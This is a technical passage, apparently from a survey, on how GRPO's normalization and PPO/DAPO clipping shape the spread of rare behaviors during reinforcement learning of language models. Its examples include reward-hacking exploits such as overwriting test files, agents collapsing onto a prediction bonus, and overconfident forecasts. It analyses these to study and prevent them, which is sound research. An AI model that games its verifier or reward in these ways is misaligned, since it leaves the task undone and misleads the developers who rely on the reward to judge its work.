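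The measured benefit depended on the training set. When Ge and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, the model trained with the division scored about 3 percentage points higher on easy questions and about 7 points higher on hard ones after 300 iterations. With a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training questions, the results with and without the division were statistically indistinguishable. The researchers attribute this to the fact that few questions still produced mixed groups, and those questions were similar enough in difficulty that they would have received similar weights even with the division.

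These two accounts are compatible, since a larger step on hard prompts is a larger weight on them. The disagreement is about what a rare success on a hard prompt represents. If the verifier is sound, it is probably a correct solution that the model should learn from quickly, and the results of Ge and colleagues support dividing by the standard deviation. If the verifier has a loophole, more of the successes on these prompts will be exploits, because honest success is rare there. The assumption that prompts do not interfere also becomes doubtful in this case, because an exploit that works on many prompts can spread from one to another through shared parameters. Ge and colleagues found that the gradients of different prompts were nearly independent at first but became increasingly coupled during training.

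None of these language-model experiments measured an exploit's share with and without the division. The nearest evidence is from image generation, where *GARDO* (2025) reports that removing only the division helps reduce reward hacking. Reward models often give very similar scores to the images in a group, and the division magnifies the small, often meaningless differences between them so that they affect the update as much as large differences would. The division also magnifies sampling noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the error in a prompt's normalized gradient when the reward is noisy, and this bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the prompt's reward.

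Both results concern groups whose rewards differ only slightly, which is also where the vanishing reward gap matters most. When every rollout in a group fails the main task, a small bonus for something else may be the only reward that varies. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) shows that in that case the bonus's coefficient cancels out of the advantage.

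## Agents rewarded for predicting their next observation: a small reward becomes the whole signal

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* provides the clearest test of this cancellation. Yu Wang, an independent researcher, trained language-model agents to do household chores in a text simulation. An agent could earn 10 for finishing a chore and at most 0.1 for predicting what it would observe next. Under GRPO, the agents learned to predict almost perfectly and stopped finishing chores. When Wang removed only the division by the group's standard deviation, the agents kept finishing chores.

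### Perfect predictions and no finished chores

The simulation, ALFWorld, describes the agent's surroundings in text, and the agent replies with a command. An episode lasts at most 50 commands. The agent receives 10 for success and 0 for failure, and loses 0.1 for each invalid command. Wang trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters for 150 updates. Each update used four attempts at each of eight chores.

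At every step the agent also had to predict a few features of its next observation, such as its location and whether any objects would be visible. A simple program compared the prediction with what actually appeared and gave it a score Φ between 0 and 1. The bonus was a coefficient λ, normally 0.1, times the improvement in this score since the previous step:

bonus at step t = λ(Φ_t − Φ_{t−1})

Over an episode, these improvements sum to the last score minus the first, so the total bonus cannot exceed 0.1, a hundredth of the reward for finishing the chore.

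Without the bonus, the 4-billion-parameter model finished about half of its chores by the end of training. With the bonus, its success rate reached 34% at update 25, began to fall around update 45 and was zero at update 85. By then its predictions were always right and its episodes ran to the 50-step limit. A second run with a different random seed also ended at zero. The smallest model's success rate reached zero at update 30 and the largest model's at update 65.

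When Wang replayed the collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter model, it visited 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for a healthy model of the same size, and 93% of its actions repeated the previous one, compared with 21%. It also issued fewer invalid commands than the healthy model. The paper's title refers to the dark-room problem, the puzzle of why a creature that minimizes surprise would not stay in a dark room where nothing happens.

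The collapsed policy is an odd exploit because it earns less reward than the behavior it replaced. It gives up a reward of 10 on every chore it would have finished for a bonus of at most 0.1, and it gets almost none of that bonus because predictions that are always perfect can't improve. Gradient ascent on expected reward would not produce this change, except through sampling noise, so the cause must be how GRPO turns rewards into advantages.

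### How the coefficient cancels

Consider a group in which every rollout fails the chore. The task reward is the same for all of them, and if no rollout contains an invalid command, only the bonuses differ. Let s_i be the total improvement in rollout i's prediction score, with mean s̄ and standard deviation σ_s over the group. The bonuses λs_i then have mean λs̄ and standard deviation λσ_s, and GRPO gives rollout i the advantage

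λ(s_i − s̄)/(λσ_s) = (s_i − s̄)/σ_s

The coefficient λ cancels during normalization, just as the reward gap did in the two-behavior model. Suppose four failed rollouts improve their prediction scores by 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. With λ at 0.1, their bonuses are 0.09, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.01, with a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.03. With λ at 0.01, the bonuses, mean and standard deviation are all ten times smaller, so the normalized advantages are the same.

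| Improvement in prediction score | Advantage without the division, λ = 0.1 | Advantage without the division, λ = 0.01 | Advantage with the division, either λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 1.67 |
| 0.3 | −0.01 | −0.001 | −0.33 |
| 0.3 | −0.01 | −0.001 | −0.33 |
| 0.1 | −0.03 | −0.003 | −1.00 |

Suppose one rollout of four in another group finishes its chore and earns 10, while the others earn 0. The mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation is about 4.33, so the successful rollout has an advantage of 1.73. GRPO therefore reinforces the best predictor in a failed group almost as strongly as this success. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the success would have an advantage of 7.5 and the best predictor 0.05, a ratio of 150 to 1.

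As the agent gets worse at its chores, more groups fail completely. If every attempt succeeds with the same probability, all four attempts in a group fail 6% of the time at a success rate of 50%, 41% of the time at 20%, and 81% of the time at 5%. A falling success rate therefore gives the bonus more influence over the shared parameters, which lowers the success rate further. Wang measured this loop in a run with groups of eight, where the fraction of groups that failed completely rose from between 0.5 and 0.6 to 1.00 and stayed there.

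### Penalties and pooled steps

The cancellation is exact only when nothing else varies within the group. If the second rollout in the table also issues one invalid command and loses 0.1, the best predictor's advantage exceeds the worst predictor's by 1.40 when λ is 0.1, but by only 0.18 when λ is 0.01, because the penalty then accounts for most of the standard deviation. Wang states the result on the condition that the bonus varies much more than the penalties, and much more than the constant of one millionth that the training program adds to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.

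If the penalties vary much more than the bonus, the advantages again hardly depend on λ, this time because the bonus has almost no effect. Either case could therefore explain runs that look the same at every coefficient.

The amplification is stronger than the example suggests because the training program treats every step of an episode as a separate sample. It calculates the mean and standard deviation over all the steps of the four attempts, up to 200 values. The largest possible advantage among n values is √(n − 1), which occurs when one value differs from n − 1 identical ones. This limit is 1.73 for four values and 14.1 for 200. (Wang uses the sample standard deviation, which makes the limits 1.5 and about 14.) The advantages that Wang recorded in failed groups reached 5 to 9 in either direction, which is above the limit for four whole trajectories.

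Pooling also removes the protection that the 0.1 limit on an episode's total bonus seemed to offer, because these advantages use each step's improvement in prediction score rather than the episode's sum. A good prediction therefore earns credit immediately, and the smaller improvement it leaves for the next step counts against that step's tokens.

### Changing one part at a time

Wang tested the explanation by changing one part of the training recipe at a time. The table gives success rates for the 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over the last six checks during training.

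| Training recipe | Success with the bonus | Success without the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, λ = 0.1 | 1.0% | 49.5% |
| GRPO, λ = 0.03 | 0.0% | |
| GRPO, λ = 0.01 | 1.0% | |
| GRPO without the division | 51.6% | 52.6% |
| GRPO without the failed groups | 39.6% | |
| PPO with a learned baseline | 37.5% | |
| Leave-one-out baseline (RLOO) | 40.6% | 44.8% |
| Whitening over the whole batch | 48.4% | 55.2% |

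Removing the division prevented the collapse completely. In a later test on 140 chores, the model trained with the bonus but no division finished 52.9%, compared with 0.7% for the model trained with both. The first model's prediction accuracy stayed between 0.49 and 0.64. The bonus did not help, since training with neither the bonus nor the division did at least as well.

The other recipes help locate the cause. RLOO, which lacks the division, did not collapse. PPO, which here used a second network to estimate the expected reward and no group statistics, did not collapse either. Whitening also avoided collapse, and its batch-wide divisor normally stays large because of the rewards for finished chores. GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that adds finer groups of individual steps and keeps the division, did collapse. Normalizing the bonus separately and capping its contribution avoided collapse but left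 the model below its baseline in the larger test.

Discarding the groups in which every attempt failed also prevented the collapse, although it zeroed 23% to 77% of the samples in each update. For this bonus, a DAPO-style filter would have to check task success, because a filter that drops only groups with identical total rewards would keep the failed groups, whose bonuses differ.

The coefficient sweep is weaker evidence for the algebra than it looks. The largest advantages showed no trend over a tenfold range, at about 7.2, 9.1 and 7.3 for coefficients of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01. But a healthy 1.7-billion-parameter agent issued invalid commands on 17% of its steps, which gives the penalty a standard deviation of about 0.038 per step. When λ is 0.01, the bonus has a standard deviation of at most 0.01. If the 4-billion-parameter agents began with similar habits, the penalty must have supplied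 most of the variation early in the λ = 0.01 run. An invalid command also receives an advantage of −7 when about one step in 50 is invalid and nothing else varies.

The agents may have first learned to avoid invalid commands, after which the penalty varied less and the bonus dominated the signal. This cannot be checked because Wang recorded only the batch averages of the penalty and the bonus. He blames the bonus mainly because the baseline runs had the same penalty, the same division and many failed groups early on, yet none of them collapsed. The sweep does show that making the coefficient ten times smaller did not prevent the collapse.

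The timing of the reduction in the coefficient λ mattered more than the size of λ. When Wang lowered it gradually to zero over most of training, success began to fall while λ was still about 0.068 and never recovered. A faster schedule that reached zero before the decline began left the model at 40.1% success. Removing the division after the collapse did not help. Success stayed at zero at all 11 checks over the next 50 updates because successful attempts had become so rare that the groups contained none to reinforce.

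### Variation alone is not enough

To separate the effect of amplified variation from the incentive to raise the prediction scores, Wang replaced the scores with random numbers that varied as much from step to step but that the agent could not influence. Success fell to 23.4%, about 26 points below the baseline, but never got stuck at zero. Amplified noise can badly damage training, but the bonus took over only when the agent could raise it by changing its behavior.

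A bonus that keeps varying and that the agent can influence does not always take over. One alternative bonus rewarded increases in prediction accuracy without penalizing decreases, and another rewarded correct recall of earlier observations. Both met these two conditions, but neither run collapsed, and success ended at 28.1% and 44.3%. Wang suggests that collapse also requires an easy behavior that maximizes the bonus, as repeating one action does for prediction, but did not test this separately. A bonus for reported confidence stopped varying because the agent soon reported high confidence every time. That run did not collapse either, which is consistent with the algebra.

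Larger groups did not prevent the collapse. With the number of attempts per update held at 32, success reached zero at update 85 for groups of four, 135 for groups of eight and 80 for groups of sixteen. Wang had predicted that the collapse would come later as groups grew, but the run with groups of sixteen collapsed earliest.

The bonus can also hurt training when a group hasn't failed completely. In WebShop, a simulated online store, the agent receives a score between 0 and 1 for how well its purchase matches a request, so groups rarely have identical task rewards. The bonus still reduced success from 60.4% to 1.0% with a catalog of 1,000 products and from 29.2% to 0.5% with the full catalog of 1.18 million. Removing the division restored success to 59.4% on the small catalog. The harm probably depends on how much the task reward varies compared with the bonus, and a failed group is the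 extreme case. The defense of the division as an adaptive step size is also weakest for failed groups, because a small variance there reflects the size of the bonus and gives no information about the task.

One author ran the experiments, using one family of models and one kind of prediction task, and ran most variations only once. In the larger test, three seeds of the plain baseline ranged from 40.7% to 48.6%, so differences such as 40.6% against 44.8% for RLOO mean little. The difference between roughly 50% and zero is far too large for variation between seeds to explain. It also appeared in two environments, so it is good evidence that the division caused the collapse in this setup.

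### Overconfident forecasts

In the dark-room experiments, the division changed the balance between groups. It can also change where training ends on a single prompt if the spread of rewards depends on chance.

In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to search news articles and report probabilities for real events, such as those on the prediction market Polymarket. The reward was the negative of the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the reported probabilities and the outcome. The Brier score is 0 for a perfect forecast and 2 for the worst possible one. This reward encourages honest forecasts because, if an event has an 80% chance of happening, a forecast of 80% gets the highest average reward.

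The division breaks this property. Suppose the event has an 80% chance, and in a group of 16 forecasts, eight give 75% and eight give 85%. If the event happens, the 85% forecasts score 0.08 higher than the 75% forecasts. If it doesn't, they score 0.32 lower. The event is four times as likely to happen as not, so the two cases balance, and mean subtraction alone does not push the forecasts in either direction on average.

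All 16 forecasts share the same outcome, so the group's standard deviation depends on what happened. In this example it is 0.04 if the event happens and 0.16 if it does not. Dividing by it puts the better forecast ahead by 2 in both cases. The higher forecast is ahead by 2 80% of the time and behind by 2 the other 20%, for an average lead of 1.2. The same calculation favors the higher of any two forecasts for this event, so training keeps raising the forecast until it reaches certainty.

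Ye and colleagues prove that, for large groups and any number of outcomes, the update acts as if each outcome's true probability were divided by the standard deviation of the scores under that outcome, and the results rescaled to add up to 1. In the example, this turns a true probability of 80% into a target of 94%, and the target rises further as the forecasts rise. The result extends an analysis of yes-or-no questions in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. With several outcomes, the distortion produces overconfidence when the more likely outcomes have the smaller standard deviations, but otherwise it may not.

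Ye and colleagues tested this with GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, using groups of 16. After 39 training steps, the average Brier score on test questions was 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without it. Slightly more than half of that gap comes from outputs with no usable forecast, which received the worst score. There were 121 of these out of 3,188 with the division and 3 without it. In a second pair of runs, which used a logarithmic score as the reward, each run had about a dozen unusable forecasts, and the gap was just as large, at 0.779 against 0.687.

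Accuracy, the share of forecasts whose most likely outcome was the right one, did not differ significantly in either pair. The models trained with the division picked the outcome about as well but were overconfident. This agrees with the theory, although the proof assumes that all forecasts in a group use the same evidence, and the agents did their own searches. The reported confidence intervals cover variation between questions but not between training runs.

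An overconfident forecast earns less on average than an honest one, so its reward gap is negative. Training still favors it because the division makes a frequent small win count as much as a rare large loss. This problem does not arise for the 0-or-1 rewards behind the three-halves law, because a response's reward there does not depend on an outcome that the whole group shares.

### A different balance between answers

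In the diversity experiment from *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao et al.), a model chooses among four answers worth 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0. Each rollout also earns a bonus equal to the fraction of the other rollouts in its group that had a different answer.

Because the bonus makes common answers less valuable, training with groups of four settles on a mixture of the two best. Let p be the share of the best one. An unusual answer gives its groupmates a bonus too, so subtracting the group mean removes part of its advantage. In a group of size G, a fraction (G − 2)/(G − 1) of the bonus remains, or two thirds when G is 4. The two answers are in balance when

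1 + (2/3)(1 − p) = 0.5 + (2/3)p

which gives p = 0.875. The effect of the division on this balance is easiest to see by listing the possible mixed groups. Each push in the table is the average change in the log-odds of the best answer, at a learning rate of 1.

| Copies of the best answer, out of four | Reward of the best answer minus the second-best | Push without the division | Push with the division |
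|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.17 | 0.219 | 0.433 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| 3 | −0.17 | −0.031 | −0.433 |

When three rollouts choose the best answer, the one rollout that chooses the second-best answer earns slightly more because of its bonus. Without the division, this small lead produces a push only a seventh as large as the one in the first row, but the division makes the two pushes equal in size. The second-best answer gains, and the balance moves to p = 0.686. The division amplifies small differences as it did in the dark-room experiments, but here it moves a stable mixture instead of causing a collapse.

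The 9-billion-parameter Qwen model that Gao and colleagues trained ended close to this balance, at 0.695. The division moves the balance less with groups of eight, from 0.792 to 0.713, and barely at all with groups of six. It also mattered less on a more realistic task, matching the spread of opinion in surveys from many countries. With groups of four, the model's squared error on that task was 0.207 with the division and 0.181 without it.

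PPO's ratio clipping has almost no effect on these resting points. The average update at a resting point is zero, so the probabilities do not start to move and there is nothing to clip. Gao and colleagues prove that, with small enough steps, the expected clipped update has exactly the same resting points as the unclipped one, no matter how tight the clipping range is or how many times training reuses each batch.

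Simulations with a small softmax policy support this. With exact averages and a clipping range of 0.2, clipping affected between 54% and 100% of samples early in training, yet every run ended at the predicted mixture. With random batches of 256 rollouts and eight updates per batch, the final mixtures differed from the prediction by at most 0.074 in total across the four answers, and by at most 0.016 for GRPO. By the same measure, the division shifts the mixture by about 0.38 with groups of four. The 9-billion-parameter runs used each batch only once, so they do not test clipping. The proof covers where training can settle, but not how much clipping delays a rare behavior before then.

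## DAPO's higher clipping limit: how PPO clipping restrains a rare behavior

PPO's ratio clipping can delay the growth of mostly rare behaviors, because it limits how much a token's probability can grow relative to its value at sampling. In March 2025 a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University loosened this limit in DAPO, the GRPO variant that also discards unanimous groups, so that rare but useful reasoning steps could spread more easily. The looser limit also allows rare exploits to spread more easily.

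### The clipped objective

PPO samples a batch of rollouts and then takes several gradient steps on it. During these steps, the policy moves away from the one that produced the rollouts. The ratio r measures this movement for each token. It is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability at sampling. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, maximize the average over tokens of

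min(rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

Here A is the token's advantage, and the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer end. The usual ε is 0.2, so the range is 0.8 to 1.2. In GRPO, every token in a rollout has the rollout's advantage.

| Advantage | Ratio inside the range | Ratio above 1 + ε | Ratio below 1 − ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Gradient raises the token's probability | No gradient | Gradient raises the token's probability |
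| Negative | Gradient lowers the token's probability | Gradient lowers the token's probability | No gradient |

Suppose a token has a positive advantage and its ratio has reached 1.3. The clipped term is 1.2A and the unclipped term is 1.3A. PPO takes the smaller, 1.2A, which is constant and so has no gradient. If the ratio has instead fallen to 0.7, the unclipped term is smaller and the token keeps its gradient. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the full rule: a token keeps its gradient if A(r − 1) ≤ 0 or |r − 1| ≤ ε.

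At the first update from a fresh batch, every ratio equals 1. Schulman and colleagues point out that the clipped and unclipped objectives agree to first order there, so a trainer that takes only one step per batch normally clips nothing. Clipping can still occur in the many systems that generate rollouts with one program and compute gradients with another, because the two programs can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even with identical parameters. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that these differences make the ratios of rare tokens especially erratic.

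Clipping therefore matters when a trainer reuses a batch or splits it across several gradient updates. DAPO samples 16 responses to each of 512 prompts and splits them into 16 parts, with one update per part. Each rollout contributes only once, but by the last part the policy has already been updated 15 times since sampling. The ratios in that part depend entirely on how the updates from earlier rollouts changed the shared parameters. Clipping usually removes an exploit's gradient there only if earlier parts have already made similar exploits more likely.

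### Why DAPO raised the upper limit

*DAPO* (2025) reports that in ordinary GRPO runs, the policy's entropy (how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens) fell quickly, and the responses to some prompts became nearly identical. The paper attributes this partly to the upper clipping limit. With an ε of 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before it loses its gradient, while a token at 90% has a limit of 108%, which it can never reach.

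The team separated the two limits, raising the upper one from 0.2 to 0.28 and leaving the lower one at 0.2. They reasoned that a looser lower limit would let training push some tokens' probabilities to zero. The new limit for a token with a 1% probability is 1.28%, and each batch allows a further small increase.

In support of this argument, tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2, and entropy stayed higher after the change. The effect on accuracy was modest. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition math problems, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 30% with plain GRPO. Excluding truncated responses from the update raised the score to 36%, and adding the higher clipping limit raised it to 38%, a gain of less than one problem. Three further changes brought it to 50%, and the largest of these gains, 8 points, came from discarding unanimous groups. Because the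 team added each change on top of the previous ones, the ablation does not measure the effect of the higher limit alone.

*CE-GPPO* (2025) offers a cleaner comparison, training two reasoning models with GRPO at both limits. The higher limit raised the AIME 2024 score from 33.4% to 40.0% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 55.3% to 59.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model. On AIME 2025, the smaller model hardly changed, going from 28.1% to 28.4%, while the larger one improved from 40.3% to 48.7%. The upper limit does seem to hold back something useful, though the benefit of raising it varies a lot.

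### Which tokens reach the limit

The two-behavior model explains why rare tokens reach the limit first. A small increase δ in log-odds multiplies a share x by about 1 + (1 − x)δ, so the same increase changes the ratio of a 1% token about ten times as much as that of a 90% token. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) derives a similar rule for whole vocabularies: after a small update, the variance of the ratio for a token with probability p is proportional to (1 − p)². The exponent measured in the paper was 1.90 ± 0.14.

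Later studies agree with DAPO about which tokens are clipped. In a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Qi and colleagues found that clipped tokens mostly had probabilities below 0.15 and often came at points where the model was uncertain what to write next. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, found that many of the tokens clipped at the upper limit were words such as "Wait," "Hmm" and "Alternatively," which often mark a change of approach. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a large reasoning model, names "However," "Recheck," "Wait" and "Aha" as clipped tokens. Qi and colleagues' list of the 50 most frequently clipped tokens in a 4-billion-parameter model also included "the," digits and mathematical symbols. A ranking by count favors common words, so it gives little information about which words are clipped unusually often.

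Clipping affects few tokens overall. Liu and colleagues put the share at about 1%. *Thinking Seeds* (2026), which used 16 updates per batch, found a rate of 1.8 to 2.8 tokens in 10,000, with the higher rate near the end of responses. The rates are low because most generated tokens already have a probability near 1. *DCPO* (2025) found that about 95% of the tokens generated by one 7-billion-parameter model had a probability above 0.9 after 60 training steps. Such a probability cannot rise by 20% without exceeding 1.

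Clipping can affect an exploit even when few tokens are clipped overall, because the choice between solving a problem and overwriting its tests can depend on one uncertain token in a response of several thousand. None of these studies tracked the tokens where that choice is made, so applying their results to exploits assumes that those tokens behave like other rare ones.

The number of updates per batch matters as much as the limit itself. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* compares 2 updates per batch with 16. Near the start of a batch, rare tokens produce much larger gradients than common ones. As the policy moves away from the one that generated the batch, clipping removes most of the rare tokens' contribution and common tokens dominate. The clipped update was similar in size to a single update on the same samples, but its direction differed by about 47 degrees.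 Clipping can therefore change what a model learns as well as how fast, even when rewards are random.

### How many batches an exploit needs

The clipping rule implies a minimum time for an exploit to spread. Suppose one token decides whether a response becomes an exploit, as when a coding agent is about to edit a file and the next token begins the name of either the source file or the test file. If everything after that choice is nearly certain, the share of responses that are exploits is about equal to the token's probability.

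If the limit held exactly, the share could grow by at most 20% per batch, so after n batches it could be at most x0 × 1.2ⁿ. Growing from 1% to 50%, a 50-fold increase, would therefore take at least 22 batches (ln 50/ln 1.2 ≈ 21.5). With DAPO's limit of 0.28, it would take at least 16.

When the exploit depends on several uncertain tokens, the limit applies to each token separately, so the allowed growth compounds. Three tokens with probabilities of about 21.5% give a combined share of 1%. If each probability grows by 20% per batch, the share grows by a factor of 1.2³, or 1.73, and 8 batches are enough.

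The following minimums are calculations from the clipping rule, not measurements from training runs. They assume that the deciding tokens start out equally likely.

| Deciding tokens | From 1% to 50%, limit 0.2 | From 1% to 50%, limit 0.28 | From 0.1% to 50%, limit 0.2 | From 0.1% to 50%, limit 0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 batches | 16 batches | 35 batches | 26 batches |
| 3 | 8 batches | 6 batches | 12 batches | 9 batches |
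| 10 | 3 batches | 2 batches | 4 batches | 3 batches |

A delay of 22 batches, or 352 updates at 16 updates per batch, matters in a short run but is minor in a run of many hundreds of batches. The clipping limit hardly restrains an exploit that depends on ten moderately likely choices, although such an exploit may be just as rare as one that depends on a single unlikely choice.

The clipping limit by itself adds little extra delay for a behavior that starts out rarer. When a single token decides the behavior, starting at 0.1% instead of 1% makes the minimum time about 1.6 times as long, compared with 1.5 times under the replicator equation and 9.4 times under the plain gradient. The increase is small because the limit allows the same proportional growth at every share, as the replicator equation does while a behavior is rare.

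In most runs, a very rare exploit grows on average much more slowly than 20% per batch because it seldom appears among the samples. Clipping then matters mainly when a few lucky early exploits would otherwise multiply the share within one batch. It can also slow the middle of a fast takeover. Under the plain gradient, proportional growth is Δx(1 − x)², where x is the exploit's share, and it peaks when the share is one third. Average growth exceeds the 0.2 limit near that peak if the exploit would otherwise go from 1% to one half in fewer than about 88 batches, but never reaches the limit in a slower takeover. Once a single deciding token's probability passes 83%, or 78% with DAPO's limit, the token can no longer reach the limit.

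The lower limit also slows the removal of an exploit. Suppose developers start to penalize a common exploit. If its deciding token can lose at most 20% of its probability per batch, going from 50% back to 1% takes at least 18 batches. With symmetric limits of 0.2, spreading from 1% to 50% takes at least 22 batches. DAPO's higher upper limit reduces that minimum to 16 but leaves the minimum for removal at 18.

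### Why the cap is soft

In practice an exploit can spread faster than these minimums. The trainer checks the ratio only before each step, so a token just inside the limit gets a full step and can end up well beyond the limit. *MiniMax-M1* describes an extreme case in which words such as "Wait" lost their gradients right after the first update from a batch. No token can be clipped at that first update, so a single step must have carried these words past the limit.

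Larger advantages make the overshoot worse. GRPO's division by the standard deviation roughly triples the advantage of a lone exploit in a group of eight. Suppose the trainer uses this rollout in every update, no other rollout affects the deciding token, and the first update without the division raises the token's probability by 2.5%. Without the division, the token's probability ratio passes the limit of 1.2 on the seventh update and stops at about 1.21. With the division, it passes the limit on the third update and stops at about 1.28. If the batch allows many updates, clipping cancels most of the speedup that the division would have given this exploit, because the division doesn't raise the limit.

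Clipping also doesn't pull a token's probability back into the allowed range. It only sets the token's own gradient to zero, and other rollouts can keep pushing the probability up. When the policy learns to avoid a failed response, the lost probability goes to the alternatives, including the exploit. In the two-behavior model, if the exploit makes up a fraction x of responses, these penalties on failures supply a fraction x of the total push on its log-odds. Clipping the exploit's own token therefore restrains it most while it is rare, removing 99% of the push when its share is 1% but only half when its share is 50%.

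The lower limit does little to stop this indirect push. If the ordinary choice has a probability of 99%, it can fall to about 79% before clipping drops its gradient, so the exploit can rise from 1% to 21% within one batch. Qi and colleagues use similar numbers to criticize ratio clipping in general. They note that a fall from 99% to 80% can stay within the usual range, while a rise from 0.01% to 1% is far outside it, even though the fall moves much more probability.

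Clipping restrains an exploit even less when prompts share parameters, because it applies only to tokens in the sampled rollouts. If 0.1% of responses use the exploit and each prompt gets 16 responses, more than 98% of prompts have no exploit tokens in the batch to clip. Updates from the few prompts that do have them can raise the exploit's share on all the others, and clipping doesn't limit that increase. Adam's momentum can also push a token's probability past the clipping limit after its gradient has dropped to zero.

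### Looser limits for useful and harmful behaviors

Raising the upper limit to 0.28 did not solve entropy collapse, the problem DAPO meant it to fix. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. In a later version of the agent, the higher limit delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. The MiniMax team also found the higher limit less effective in its setup, which used 16 rounds of updates per batch.

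MiniMax replaced clipping with CISPO, which caps the ratio that multiplies a token's gradient but never sets the gradient to zero. A token's probability can therefore keep rising after the ratio passes the limit. In *MiniMax-M1*, CISPO matched DAPO's AIME 2024 score in half the training steps, and *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that the company's next models also used it. CISPO removes the cap on how much a rare exploit's probability can grow per batch and limits only the weight of each gradient step.

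Other proposals loosen the limit for rare tokens. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) objects that a uniformly higher limit also lets common tokens keep gaining probability, which makes the policy less diverse. It makes the upper limit larger for rare tokens and smaller for common ones. Qi and colleagues go further with DPPO, which limits the change in a token's probability instead of the ratio. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) describes the ratio limit as relative and DPPO's limit as absolute. Under an absolute limit of 0.2, one of the values Qi and colleagues used, a single-token exploit could go from 1% to above 50% in three batches. It could do the same from 0.1%, so being rarer barely slows the exploit.

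Removing clipping altogether is risky. In seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average normalized score of 0.82 with clipping at an ε of 0.2, and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. *MOER* (2026) reports that LUFFY, a method without clipping that learns partly from another policy's responses, collapsed when it took four gradient steps per batch. MOER, which clips, stayed stable, although the two methods differ in other ways. CISPO has had mixed results. In *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?*, CISPO's score on an arithmetic puzzle dropped from 74% with 2 updates per batch to 55% with 16, while DAPO's stayed near 74%.

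Training may stay stable without the upper clipping limit, which restrains rare exploits. Qi and colleagues began with an unclipped method that collapsed and added the smallest restriction that would stabilize it. Blocking updates on penalized tokens whose probability had already dropped by at least 0.5 was enough, and rewarded tokens needed no limit. Their test used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1,460 math problems. If the result holds more widely, developers could loosen the upper limit without an obvious loss of stability, and an exploit's probability could then rise further before clipping blocked the update.

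It is less clear whether a looser upper limit speeds learning. When Qi and colleagues removed only the upper limit for tokens with probabilities below 0.1, entropy stayed high but learning was hardly faster. Removing only the lower limit sped up early learning, but entropy later collapsed. Removing both limits worked best. These runs started from DAPO's upper limit of 0.28, so they don't contradict the gains that *CE-GPPO* found when the limit was raised from 0.2 to 0.28.

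Neither limit depends on why a token earned its reward, so a rare token that begins an exploit gets the same extra room to become more likely as one that begins a correct solution, if they have the same probability and advantage. The closest available evidence on exploits comes from another experiment by Qi and colleagues, who trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model against a learned reward model. At step 150, DPPO had reached a reward of 51.3, compared with 36.7 for GRPO. DPPO also had a higher length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, a separate test of response quality, at 80.9% compared with 77.1%.

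By step 450, DPPO's reward had risen to 70.3 and GRPO's to 45.2. Qi and colleagues reported the step-150 model because later ones earned more reward but scored lower on AlpacaEval, which they interpret as reward hacking. DPPO thus improved quality at first, but its reward kept rising after quality began to fall. The experiment doesn't show that the looser limit caused more hacking, because the paper doesn't compare the two methods' AlpacaEval scores at equal reward.

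## Training on random rewards: clipping can favor a behavior that earns nothing extra

If every behavior earns the same reward on average, the reward gap is zero, and both the replicator equation and the plain policy gradient predict no systematic change in any behavior's share. Experimenters can create this situation by flipping a coin for each reward, whatever the response. Any consistent change must then come from the training algorithm. Such experiments suggest that PPO's clipping shifts share from rare behaviors to common ones, although researchers disagree about how much of the results clipping explains.

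### A coin-flip reward with two behaviors

Suppose a policy produces a rare behavior 10% of the time and a common one 90% of the time, and a single token determines which one occurs. Each rollout gets an advantage of +1 or −1 with equal probability. As long as clipping drops no gradients, the gradients from rewarded and penalized rollouts cancel on average.

The gradients from rewarded and penalized rollouts don't cancel exactly in any one batch, so the first few updates move the shares slightly at random. With clipping limits of 0.2, the rare token's range is 8% to 12%. If its share randomly rises to 13%, clipping drops the gradient from its rewarded rollouts but keeps the gradient from its penalized ones, so the average push is downward. If its share falls to 7%, the reverse happens and the average push is upward. The common token's range is 72% to 108%, so its share stays inside that range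 in both cases.

| Rare behavior's share after a few updates | Ratio to its share at sampling | Its rollouts that keep their gradient | Average push on its log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 1.3 | Penalized only | −0.057 |
| 10% | 1.0 | Rewarded and penalized | 0 |
| 7% | 0.7 | Rewarded only | +0.033 |

Both limits pull the rare behavior back toward its share at sampling, but the upper limit pulls harder because the plain gradient's push is proportional to x(1 − x). The upper limit also takes effect sooner, since the log-odds need to rise by only 0.20 to go from 10% to 12% but must fall by 0.25 to reach 8%. Over many batches, clipping therefore cuts short more of the rare behavior's chance gains than its chance losses, and its log-odds tend to fall. If both behaviors start at 50%, the limits are symmetric and clipping favors neither.

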